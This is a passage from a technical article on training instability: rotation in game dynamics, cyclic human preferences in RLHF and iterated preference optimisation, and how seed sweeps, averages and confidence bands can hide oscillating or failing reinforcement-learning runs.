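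An antisymmetric part in the Jacobian doesn't by itself prove that learning rotates. If two parameters share one objective but have different learning rates, their Jacobian is not symmetric, but its eigenvalues are still real and learning doesn't rotate. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) makes the wider objection that the split depends on the coordinates used to describe the policies, and that a game cannot in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. The eigenvalues at a resting point don't depend on the coordinates, so they are a more reliable test for rotation.

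### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the same problem with policies in place of abstract parameters. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

Suppose first that both players can play only deterministic policies. If both show heads, the matcher's opponent gains by switching to tails. The matcher then gains by switching to tails, the opponent goes back to heads, and the matcher follows, which returns them to the start. None of the four combinations is stable, so learners that keep switching to better replies must cycle. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) points out that some value-based methods are in this position because they cannot express a random policy.

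A policy-gradient learner can randomise, so it can represent the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the other player show heads. The matcher's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. With x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, the payoff is 4xy, which is the xy game again with a constant factor. The players therefore move around the equilibrium even when their gradients are exact.

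The rotation barely shows in the reward curve. If p and q circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.1, each swings between 40% and 60% heads, but the payoff moves only between −0.02 and +0.02. An opponent who knew that p had reached 0.6 could win an average of 0.2 per round by always showing tails. A team that tracked only the score between the two current players would probably mistake the run for one that had settled, with a little noise.

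These proofs cover plain gradient play, and practical methods add terms that change the dynamics. Rudolph and colleagues ran seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, such as Liar's Dice and variants of tic-tac-toe, in a total of 7,000 training runs. They measured *exploitability*, the amount that a worst-case opponent would win. Four algorithms built on game theory failed to beat three general policy-gradient methods, PPO among them. One of those three was already known to work in such games with a stronger bonus for randomness than single-agent training normally uses, and such a bonus pulls towards mixed play much as the extra cost c does above. (Whether a loop tamed in this way is cured is a question for the discussion of tuning.)

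### A single reward cannot hold a cycle

The reward model in RLHF is usually a *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Such a cycle can arise even when every annotator's preferences are consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

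The rewards a model learns from these people depend on which pairs they saw. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model ranks A first and predicts that 80% would choose A over C, when a third would. If the data leave out A against B instead, the model ranks B first. If the data contain all three pairs in equal numbers, the three rewards are equal.

A frozen reward model gives the policy one fixed objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, even if the reward model fits the preferences badly. The argument against cycles therefore applies, so cyclic preferences cannot make ordinary RLHF rotate. They can make training rotate if it uses the pairwise preferences directly and compares the policy's answers with each other, or if the team keeps refitting the reward model to pairs of answers that the latest policy wrote.

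### When the current model shapes its next round

The clearest proof concerns loops of this kind. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated rounds of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that seeks a high win rate against a set of sampled answers and penalises distance from a reference model. They assume one prompt and a fixed list of answers. The matrix P holds the probability that people prefer each answer to each other one. Each round then has an exact solution:

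log π(next) = α · log π + (1 − α) · log π_ref + β · P · [λπ + (1 − λ)π₀] + constant

Here π is the current policy, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three settings control the loop:

- α is the degree to which the reference follows the current model (it is not the learning rate here). At 0 the reference is always the fixed model π_ref, and at 1 it is always the latest model.
- λ is the share of the compared answers that the current model writes. The rest come from a fixed source π₀.
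- β is the strength of each update. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

The formula uses the true preferences, so it has no sampling noise. Any failure to settle is structural.

Take three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 1/2 + a, and let π_ref and π₀ be uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point. Suppose the policy is slightly off it. The moving reference keeps a fraction α of the displacement. The preference term adds a piece at right angles to it, scaled by βλa/√3. By Pythagoras, one round multiplies the displacement by √(α² + a²β²λ²/3), and the resting point is unstable when

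α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

Chen and colleagues prove that policies starting near the uniform one then oscillate persistently and don't converge. They also prove a condition that guarantees convergence from every starting policy, for any preference matrix:

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The last factor is the largest ratio by which the matrix P, with 1/2 subtracted from each entry, can stretch a vector. For the three-answer cycle, this ratio is a√3.

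Suppose a = 0.3, so that each answer beats the next 80% of the time, and let α = 0.5 and λ = 1. The instability condition becomes 0.25 + 0.03β² > 1, so the oscillation begins at β = 5. At that value, the displacement rotates 60 degrees per round, completing a full turn every six rounds. The favourite changes from A to C to B and back to A, and each new favourite beats the previous one. The guarantee requires 0.5 + 0.26β < 1, which holds for β below about 1.92.

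For β between 1.92 and 5, the resting point is locally stable. At β = 4, a small displacement spirals in, halving about every four rounds. But the global guarantee doesn't apply in this range, so a policy that starts far away might conceivably behave differently. The guarantee is limited because it covers the worst case. It adds the two pieces of the displacement as if they pointed the same way, and it assumes the greatest sensitivity any policy could have.

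The same calculation for other values of α, still with a = 0.3 and λ = 1, shows how much the moving reference matters.

| α | Convergence guaranteed for β below | Unstable for β above | Rounds per turn when instability begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.00 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 | 14 |
| 1 | no value | 0 | no fixed number |

If the reference always equals the latest model, the loop is unstable no matter how small the updates are. Taking half the answers from the fixed source halves λ, which doubles every threshold in the middle two columns. If α is below 1, the pull of π_ref keeps the log-probabilities within a fixed range, so an unstable policy circulates instead of moving to an extreme.

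In this example, removing the noise to test for structural failure can hide the failure. A noise-free run that starts exactly at the uniform policy stays there, even when that policy is unstable. Any small displacement starts the policy rotating, and the rotation continues without further noise.

Chen and colleagues also simulated the formula on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept only the 118 preference matrices with a cycle and the 4,924 that were *strongly transitive*, meaning that the answers can be ranked and preferences are at least as strong between answers further apart in the ranking.

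Over 3,000 rounds, the policies on the cyclic matrices swung more widely on average as α or the product βλ grew. The size of the swings varied greatly between matrices, and the theorem does not guarantee that all of them oscillate at the same settings. Some may contain a fourth answer that beats the three in the cycle, since a matrix counted as cyclic if it contained any cycle.

The figure of 118 is only weak evidence of how cyclic people's preferences are. Scores on any single attribute always give a ranking, so these cycles required both disagreement between attributes and the random draw that mixed them. Each policy in the simulations was also just a list of four probabilities, not a language model.

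In a further test, the researchers replaced the true preferences with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair, drawn once per repeat and then held fixed. The strong oscillations remained, but their timing and size differed so much between the 50 repeats that they cancelled out in the average. These differences came from the estimates rather than from noise in the training, since each repeat was a noise-free run of a slightly different game.

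### Collapse when the preferences agree

The loop can still do harm when preferences have no cycles. Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences are strongly transitive and the reference always equals the latest model, the policy ends up giving all its probability to the best answer.

If the better of two neighbouring answers in the ranking has a win rate against the sampled answers that is at least δ higher, each round adds at least βδ to the log of the ratio between their probabilities. A fraction α of the previous log-ratio also carries over through the reference. If π_ref is uniform, the log-ratio levels out at βδ/(1 − α) or more. With β = 1, δ = 0.05 and four answers, the best answer ends with at least 29% of the probability for α = 0.5, at least 64% for α = 0.95 and at least 99% for α = 0.99. At α = 1, the log-ratio grows without bound.

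The simulations on the 4,924 transitive matrices mostly agreed with the theorem, with diversity falling close to zero as α and β rose. The theorem's discussion also lists a larger λ, the share of the model's own answers, among the causes of collapse, but when the researchers increased λ separately, the final policies became slightly more diverse.

In this kind of collapse, the loop converges to the policy with the highest win rate. More data per round would not prevent it, and it would occur with every seed. The same loop can therefore rotate or collapse depending on the preferences. The two theorems suggest largely the same remedies, a fixed reference and weaker updates.

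### Averages that converge and policies that do not

In matching pennies, the players never settle, but their average play over a full cycle is the equilibrium. Many guarantees for learning in games cover only the average of all policies so far, not the *last iterate*, which is the policy that exists when training stops. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) cites a 2018 result that many standard algorithms succeed when their policies are averaged but fail in the last iterate.

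The difference matters in practice for language models because, as Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, using the average would mean storing and running every past model. Their aim is *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that people prefer to any other at least half the time. In the three-answer cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

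EGPO changes the update rule instead of the game. The learner takes a trial step, computes the update at the trial point, and then applies that update from its original point. In the xy game with α = 0.1, an ordinary step increases the distance from the equilibrium by 0.5%, while a look-ahead step reduces it by 0.5%. Both methods use exact gradients with the same objectives and learning rate, so the failure to converge came from the update rule as much as from the game.

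The guarantees differ in what converges and what it converges to. In the table, the *regularised* equilibrium is the equilibrium of a game with an added penalty for moving away from a reference model. All rows except the last follow the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | Does the guarantee cover the final policy? | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | No | The average approaches the original equilibrium; halving the error takes about 4 times as many updates |
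| ONPO | No | The same, but halving the error takes about twice as many updates |
| INPO | Yes | Approaches the regularised equilibrium, if the policy never strays far from the reference |
| MPO | Yes | Approaches the regularised equilibrium geometrically, and the original one eventually |
| EGPO | Yes | Approaches the regularised equilibrium geometrically; can reach any chosen distance from the original one |
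| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Yes | Approaches the original equilibrium geometrically after an initial phase, if some equilibrium uses every answer |

The last row comes from *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its condition is hard for a language model to meet, because it fails if even one possible answer is so poor that every equilibrium gives it zero probability.

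With noise, EGPO converges at the same rate but keeps a lasting error that is proportional to the noise variance and grows as the penalty weakens. When players see only the noisy payoffs of the actions they try, the known rates for the final policy are much slower. In the 2026 result on uncoupled learning, the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. A run of realistic length could therefore look unsettled even though the method is proven to converge.

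All the guarantees in the table assume a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In a neural network, adjusting the number for one answer also changes the numbers for others, and none of the proofs covers that case.

### How cyclic real preferences are

How much this matters depends on whether real preferences contain cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test. A single reward can reproduce a set of preferences only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the Condorcet example, each of the three log-odds is 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 rather than zero.

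Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part of the log-odds, which no single reward could express, made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The cyclic part is therefore real but small, and using the best single reward loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison after accounting for noise.

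Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about training. First, it compares whole models, using votes pooled over many prompts and people, whereas a policy learns to choose between answers to one prompt. Second, the sum can be nonzero without a majority cycle. Xing gives a case where the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent ranking, but the preference for B over C is much stronger than the other two. The sum is then nonzero, and the best-fitting reward wrongly ranks B above A. This error in the reward is lasting, but it does not give the policy a cycle to follow.

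Even a true majority cycle may be harmless if one answer beats all the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that preferences without such a winner must contain a cycle, while preferences with one may or may not. The winner is preferred more than half the time against any mixture that includes other answers, so small updates based on the policy's own answers keep raising its probability even if the other answers form cycles. Chatbot Arena data seem to contain such a winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from Chatbot Arena, although the models did not form a consistent order.

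Many teams now use a language model as the judge, and its preferences can be cyclic too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) presented sets of three answers to two older judges. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent preferences on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models that wrote the answers were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. A bias towards answers in a particular position caused some of the inconsistency. When the researchers averaged over both answer orders and all instructions, no cycles between models remained. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cyclic choices can result from pooling several rankings, each consistent in itself, as with the three groups of annotators.

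Modelling the cycles explicitly has brought modest gains so far. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a preference model that adds a separate cyclic part to a scalar reward. With a small base model, this improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 1.23%. The gain is weak evidence of cycles, because the extra part also gives the model more freedom to fit the data.

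Weak preference cycles make rotation both rarer and slower. If each of three answers beats the next only 53% of the time (a = 0.03), then with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, iterated IPO becomes unstable only above β = 50, ten times the earlier threshold. If the reference always equals the latest model, the loop is unstable at any β, but at β = 1 a full turn takes about 360 rounds and a displacement takes about 4,600 rounds to double. A ten-round project would see a slight drift in one direction, which sampling noise could easily hide.

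## Repeated runs: what a sweep over seeds shows and misses

Nobody can write out a large network's mean update and follow it by hand, as is done in the proofs for small problems. Researchers instead train the same system several times with different seeds and compare the results. With enough runs, this sweep measures seed variance well, but it is much weaker evidence about what causes the variance. The usual plot, an average curve with a shaded band, can also hide a cycle.

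### From five seeds to a hundred

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested whether an average of five runs, a common number at the time, is reliable. They trained two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and the half-cheetah, with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. Using the best settings they could find, they ran ten seeds, split them at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. On half-cheetah, the two averages looked as if they came from two different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the spread inside each group, gave p = 0.0016 when averaged over training. On the hopper, the same procedure found no significant difference (p = 0.18).

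*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made the half-cheetah result widely known. Both papers report the same test values to the last digit, so they count as one finding. Henderson and colleagues also compared three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size. On half-cheetah, the average returns over five seeds each were 1,939, 834 and 205. A sweep over seeds within any one implementation would not reveal that gap, because every run shares the same code.

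The split into two groups shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a test with a 5% error rate should flag about six of them by chance. To estimate the frequency, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, took 42 half-cheetah runs of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that learns from stored experience. They repeatedly drew two random groups from these runs and tested for a difference. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any significant difference was a false alarm. With five runs per group, a t-test that allows for unequal spreads gave false alarms slightly more often than its nominal 5%, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs, gave them about 10% of the time. In the paper's opening example, two sets of five runs from the same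 DDPG program, presented as different algorithms, differed at p = 0.031.

Small samples also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, which averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds, and a t-test gave p = 0.1. From the spread of the runs, they calculated that a test on five seeds would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the time, and a test on ten seeds 19% of the time. With ten seeds, the test gave p = 0.0037.

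*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how the number of runs affects reported results on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where each agent gets only 100,000 steps of play. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small random subsets to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. Results were usually summarized by averaging the scores for each game and taking the median across games. Estimating this median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. The median was also biased when computed from few runs. For one algorithm, its expected value with five runs differed by 0.03 from its expected value with 100 runs, which is more than a third of the algorithm's 0.08 lead over a rival.

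Some papers reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone reversed one published ranking. Reporting the best score also favours unstable training, because a run that swings 20 points either side of its average is reported at 20 points above that average, while a steady run is reported at its average.

Their recommended summary is the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores, reported with a bootstrap interval. It makes comparisons between algorithms more reliable, but it discards the runs needed to detect instability. If a quarter of the seeds fail on a single task, the interquartile mean is the same as if none had failed. In the earlier problem with two end states, it would be a perfect 2.

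### How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose two algorithms have the same standard deviation σ across seeds, and their true averages differ by Δ. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect the difference 80% of the time, the number of seeds per algorithm is about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, applies the formula to a measured σ of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per algorithm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99, because halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds required.

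The formula's accuracy depends on the value of σ, which usually comes from a small pilot. In a simulation by Colas and colleagues where the true σ was 1, five pilot runs underestimated it by 0.06 on average, but an underestimate of 0.40 was well within the normal range. A researcher with that estimate would plan for 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 runs in the pilot.

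Comparing two algorithms sometimes takes fewer seeds if each seed is used for one run of each. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, pairing multiplies the number of seeds needed by 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.9 a tenth of the seeds would do. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy, where the two versions differed by one policy instrument. Pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate worse when the correlation is negative.

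Finding out whether some runs fail requires a different calculation from comparing two averages. If a share f of all runs fail, the chance that n seeds include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 10%, three seeds miss the problem 73% of the time, five seeds 59% and ten seeds 35%. It takes 29 seeds to bring the figure below 5%. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which used 250 runs per setting, reports that with one step size, a DQN that learns to land a simulated spacecraft usually scores well but has a long tail of poor results. An average over three seeds would most likely include only good runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

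The number of seeds varies widely among 2026 papers. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, ran five seeds for each of 64 settings per method and task, which took roughly 10,000 hours of compute on expensive GPUs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports results on several simulated robot tasks from three seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses ten seeds in its main results and checked that choice with 20 seeds on eight tasks. Three seeds were too few to rank the methods. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them. Close agreement between three runs is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm is stable.

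### What a hundred seeds per task look like

The most thorough recent sweep is in Tanaka and Mahmood's *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy actor-critic method that rewards randomness in the policy, on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds per task for each algorithm. PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and SAC runs 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes.

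Tanaka and Mahmood applied the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality to the scores for each combination of algorithm and task, and found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases. If the scores were normally distributed, the test would find one in only 5% of cases. With 100 runs, the test also detects departures too small to matter, so the scores were not necessarily far from normal in all of those cases. By eye, the distributions were either roughly normal, lopsided with one peak, or two-peaked.

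PPO on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, was one of the two-peaked cases. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero, and all of these lay outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. In a simplified version where 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 1, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the band runs from 0.24 to 1.16. It excludes every failed run and extends past the best possible score. Whenever there are only two outcomes and fewer than half the runs fail, the failures lie below the band.

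A confidence interval hides them even more, because it measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of the runs. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n, so the interval narrows as seeds are added. In the simplified example, the usual 95% interval for the mean is 0.42 to 0.98 with ten seeds and 0.61 to 0.79 with 100. With 10,000 seeds it would be about 0.69 to 0.71, although 30% of the runs would still fail and no run would score anywhere near 0.7. For readers who care about individual agents, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends a *tolerance interval*, a range that covers a chosen share of all possible runs with a chosen confidence. The range from the worst to the best of 46 runs, for example, covers at least 90% of possible runs with 95% confidence.

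Tanaka and Mahmood prefer a simpler measure, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed runs as a share of the task's score range. Across 21 tasks, this distance averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. It averaged 12% for TD-MPC and 18% for TD-MPC2, which both plan with a learned model of the environment. In their experiments with ordinary supervised learning, it never exceeded 5%. The algorithms are only loosely comparable because their training budgets differed by up to twentyfold.

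They had started from 48 tasks and dropped 27 on which at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. Without this step, an algorithm that failed consistently would have looked reliable. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) notes the same bias in its own analysis, because a method that fails uniformly has little seed variance to explain.

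### Separating training seeds, test environments and evaluation noise

Part of the spread between runs is evaluation noise, and its size depends on the policy as well as the environment. In *Beyond Expected Return* (2024), Flageat, Lim and Cully tested each trained policy 256 times on a simulated four-legged robot, with random disturbances to the robot's actions. A single score typically differed from the policy's median by 119 points for policies trained with SAC and by less than 1 point for policies from an evolutionary method, which scored lower on average. Enough test episodes for one algorithm may therefore be far too few for another.

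*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated the sources of variation in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only the cells in front of it. The audit compared an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, with an MLP, a simpler network that has no memory. Each was trained from 30 seeds to pick up a red ball, then tested on 64 maps. To make that separation, Reveron-Fonseca froze the final weights and tested each agent three more times on the same maps, changing only the random choice of actions.

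The outcome of one episode is then the sum of an overall average and four deviations: one for the training seed, one for the map, one for that seed on that map, and one for chance in the episode itself. Comparing the averages over seeds, maps and repeats gives an estimate of the variance of each part. The difficulty of a map affects every agent on the shared set equally, so it drops out when we compare their scores. If each agent plays M maps once, the variance between seeds is

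V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed on map) / M + σ²(chance) / M

For the MLP, the three variances were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. With M = 64, the terms become 0.0032, 0.0003 and 0.0021, so evaluation noise makes up 37% of the total. For the LSTM, its share was 16%. This is partly because the LSTM succeeded more often, 84% of the time against 59%, and a yes-or-no outcome varies most when the success rate is near 50%.

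By the audit's calculation, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points between the two networks takes 43 paired seeds with one evaluation each, or 36 with three. More evaluations help little because most of the variance comes from training. If the claim is about new maps rather than the fixed 64, the variance between maps must be included again. Estimating the gap to within 5 points would then take 178 seeds instead of 21, and adding maps would be far more efficient.

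Turning a score into a pass/fail verdict makes evaluation noise much worse. The audit counted a task as "acquired" once success on 32 validation maps reached a threshold, normally 75%, at two consecutive checkpoints. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, even though the weights were identical. Evaluation noise accounted for about 76% of the variance in the verdict. Runs just above and just below the threshold are nearly the same but get opposite verdicts. The same caution applies to any count of runs that "collapsed" or "converged" under a fixed cut-off.

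The seed part of the decomposition uses only the weights at the end of training, so it still mixes several causes. Those weights may differ because the runs settled in different places, because sampling noise was still moving them, or because the runs were at different points of a cycle. The decomposition counts all three as real differences between seeds.

### How an average hides a cycle

Suppose that every run in a sweep cycles forever. Its score at time t is

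m + A · sin(ωt + φ)

where m is the average level, A the amplitude and ω the speed of the cycle. The phase φ, the position in the cycle, differs at random from run to run. When we average n such curves, the peaks of some runs cancel the troughs of others. The result is still a wave of the same period, but its typical amplitude is only A/√n. The standard deviation across seeds does not shrink, because at any moment the runs are scattered over the whole cycle. It stays near A/√2, or 0.71A.

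For runs that each swing 20 points above and below their average level, the figures are:

| Number of runs | Typical amplitude of the average curve | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 1.4 |

With 25 or more runs, the plot is a nearly flat line with a wide band, like the averaged curve of Young and Sutton's oscillating problem. A ripple remains in the average, but it doesn't alert the reader because it is always about as large as the fluctuation that the error bars lead them to ignore. A ripple of amplitude 4.0 has a standard deviation over time of 2.8, which is exactly the standard error for 25 runs. The two agree for any number of runs, and both shrink as seeds are added.

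The average over seeds can even appear to converge. Runs that start from similar policies often begin their cycles in step, then drift apart because their periods differ slightly. If the standard deviation of the periods is 5% of their mean, the average keeps 95% of the full amplitude after one cycle, 64% after three, 29% after five and 9% after seven. The plotted oscillation dies away as it would in a stable spiral, even though every run is still oscillating at full amplitude.

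Smoothing causes a similar problem within each run. A moving average as long as one period removes the cycle, and so does a score that averages over all of training, like the one Tanaka and Mahmood used. If the runs cycled around the same level, the spread between seeds on such a score would be close to zero.

The remedy is to calculate each run's own behaviour before averaging anything. Three quantities from the late part of training separate the explanations that a line with a band confuses:

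| What the runs are doing | Average level of each run | Swing between checkpoints of one run | Repeated tests of one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling out of step | Similar | Large | Agree |
| Settled in different places | Different | Small | Agree |
| Settled in one place, with noisy tests | Similar | Large | Disagree |

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports the typical standard deviation within a run over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. It was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of DQN on two tasks, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. When the researchers scored each run by its final checkpoint alone, without smoothing, the spread across DQN seeds grew. Some of the difference between seeds in a table of final scores would therefore come from movement within runs.

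The safest plot draws every run as a thin line, and with five or ten seeds nothing else is needed. For larger sweeps, Tanaka and Mahmood rank the runs by performance and highlight those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each highlighted line shows an actual run, whereas the average at each moment can trace a path that no run followed. Their curves still group neighbouring episodes into bins, so the bins must be much shorter than any suspected cycle.

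Even a perfect plot of individual runs cannot distinguish a limit cycle from a cycle sustained by noise, because both make the runs oscillate out of step with each other. All the seeds in a sweep have noise of the same size, so running more seeds cannot show whether the oscillations would die out without noise.

### What two peaks do and do not imply

A histogram of final scores with two peaks looks like proof of multiple attractors. In practice several other mechanisms produce the same shape.

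Cycling can produce two peaks in the distribution of final scores across seeds. If the score follows a sine wave, it changes slowly near its turning points and quickly through the middle, so runs that stop at a random phase cluster near the extremes. About half of them score within the outer 15% of the range at one end or the other, and only about 6% fall in the middle tenth. Scoring the same runs again somewhat later can distinguish cycling from settling at different attractors, because only cycling runs move between the peaks.

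The scoring scale can also create a peak. *RLDISCOVER* used language models to write new learning algorithms and tested one on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. Runs either solved the task with a score near −130 or failed at exactly −200. An agent gets −200, the lowest possible score, whenever it does not reach the top in time, so one that nearly succeeds scores the same as one that has learned nothing. The same program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each sample. The baseline it was meant to beat scored −200 on all ten seeds, so its standard deviation was zero.

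Some runs in the lower peak might escape if training continued past the fixed budget, since some of Young and Sutton's small deep Q-networks left the inferior policy late. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes training in which some seeds stall at a low score and others escape, with identical code, data and settings. The researchers found no evidence that inactive neurons, a skewed choice of training problems or a breakdown of the network's internal representation caused the stalls. When they changed the order in which the agent received its problems, six of eight runs escaped, but with so few runs the true escape rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

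If attractors are the explanation, the next question is whether the start of a run decides its outcome. Sharma suspects that it does in the simulated economy, where each seed seemed to lead to one of a few tax regimes. Adding the new policy instrument moved average output by less than 15% of the typical difference between seeds. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found the opposite in simulated robot control, using pairs of runs that shared initial weights and first experience but differed in all later randomness. Across ten such pairs per task, the two runs' scores hardly correlated. On some of these tasks, most of the variance came from a few runs that never learned anything. The shared start therefore did not seem to cause these failures, though ten pairs per task can contain only a handful of them.

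That finding is compatible with the large spread Nagarajan and colleagues saw on Breakout when only the initial weights varied. Varying any one source of randomness can produce a wide spread in results, even if holding that source fixed does not reduce the spread.

When the scores have two peaks, the overall average describes neither group of runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a study of language models trained without reinforcement learning, reports the share of runs that succeed and the average score of those that do. Reporting both shows changes that the overall average can hide. For example, if an algorithm's successful runs improve from 0.8 to 0.9 while its success rate falls from 90% to 80%, its overall average stays at 0.72 if failures score zero, even though the algorithm has become less reliable.

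To find when the groups separate, a team can restart several runs from one saved checkpoint with different seeds. Töpperwien and colleagues did this for another purpose, and their seeds affected only the order and labelling of the stored data after the restart. If the branches from an early checkpoint end in both peaks but those from a later checkpoint all end in one, the outcome was decided between those two checkpoints.

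## Measurements inside a single run

A sweep compares different runs, but a cycle occurs within one run, so looking for it requires policies saved at regular intervals during that run, called *checkpoints*. Researchers can use these to check whether the policy returned to earlier behaviour and which way it moved. Every such measurement needs a baseline, the result that noise alone would give, because random movement often looks orderly.

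### Why the return curve can stay flat

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. If the game is symmetric, so that both sides have the same options and payoffs, any policy wins half its games against its own copy. The win rate therefore stays at 50% whether the agent improves, gets worse or cycles through the same strategies. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) makes the same point about programs that evolve against each other. A score against current opponents cannot distinguish between progress, cycling and random drift, because the opponents change too.

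An agent can get worse at its task while getting better at beating earlier versions of itself. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) describes this risk for a method that turns a single-player problem into a contest with an earlier version of the agent, scored only by the sign of the difference in reward. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point higher than the old one on nine problems out of ten and 20 points lower on the tenth. It wins 90% of the contests, but its average score is 1.1 points lower.

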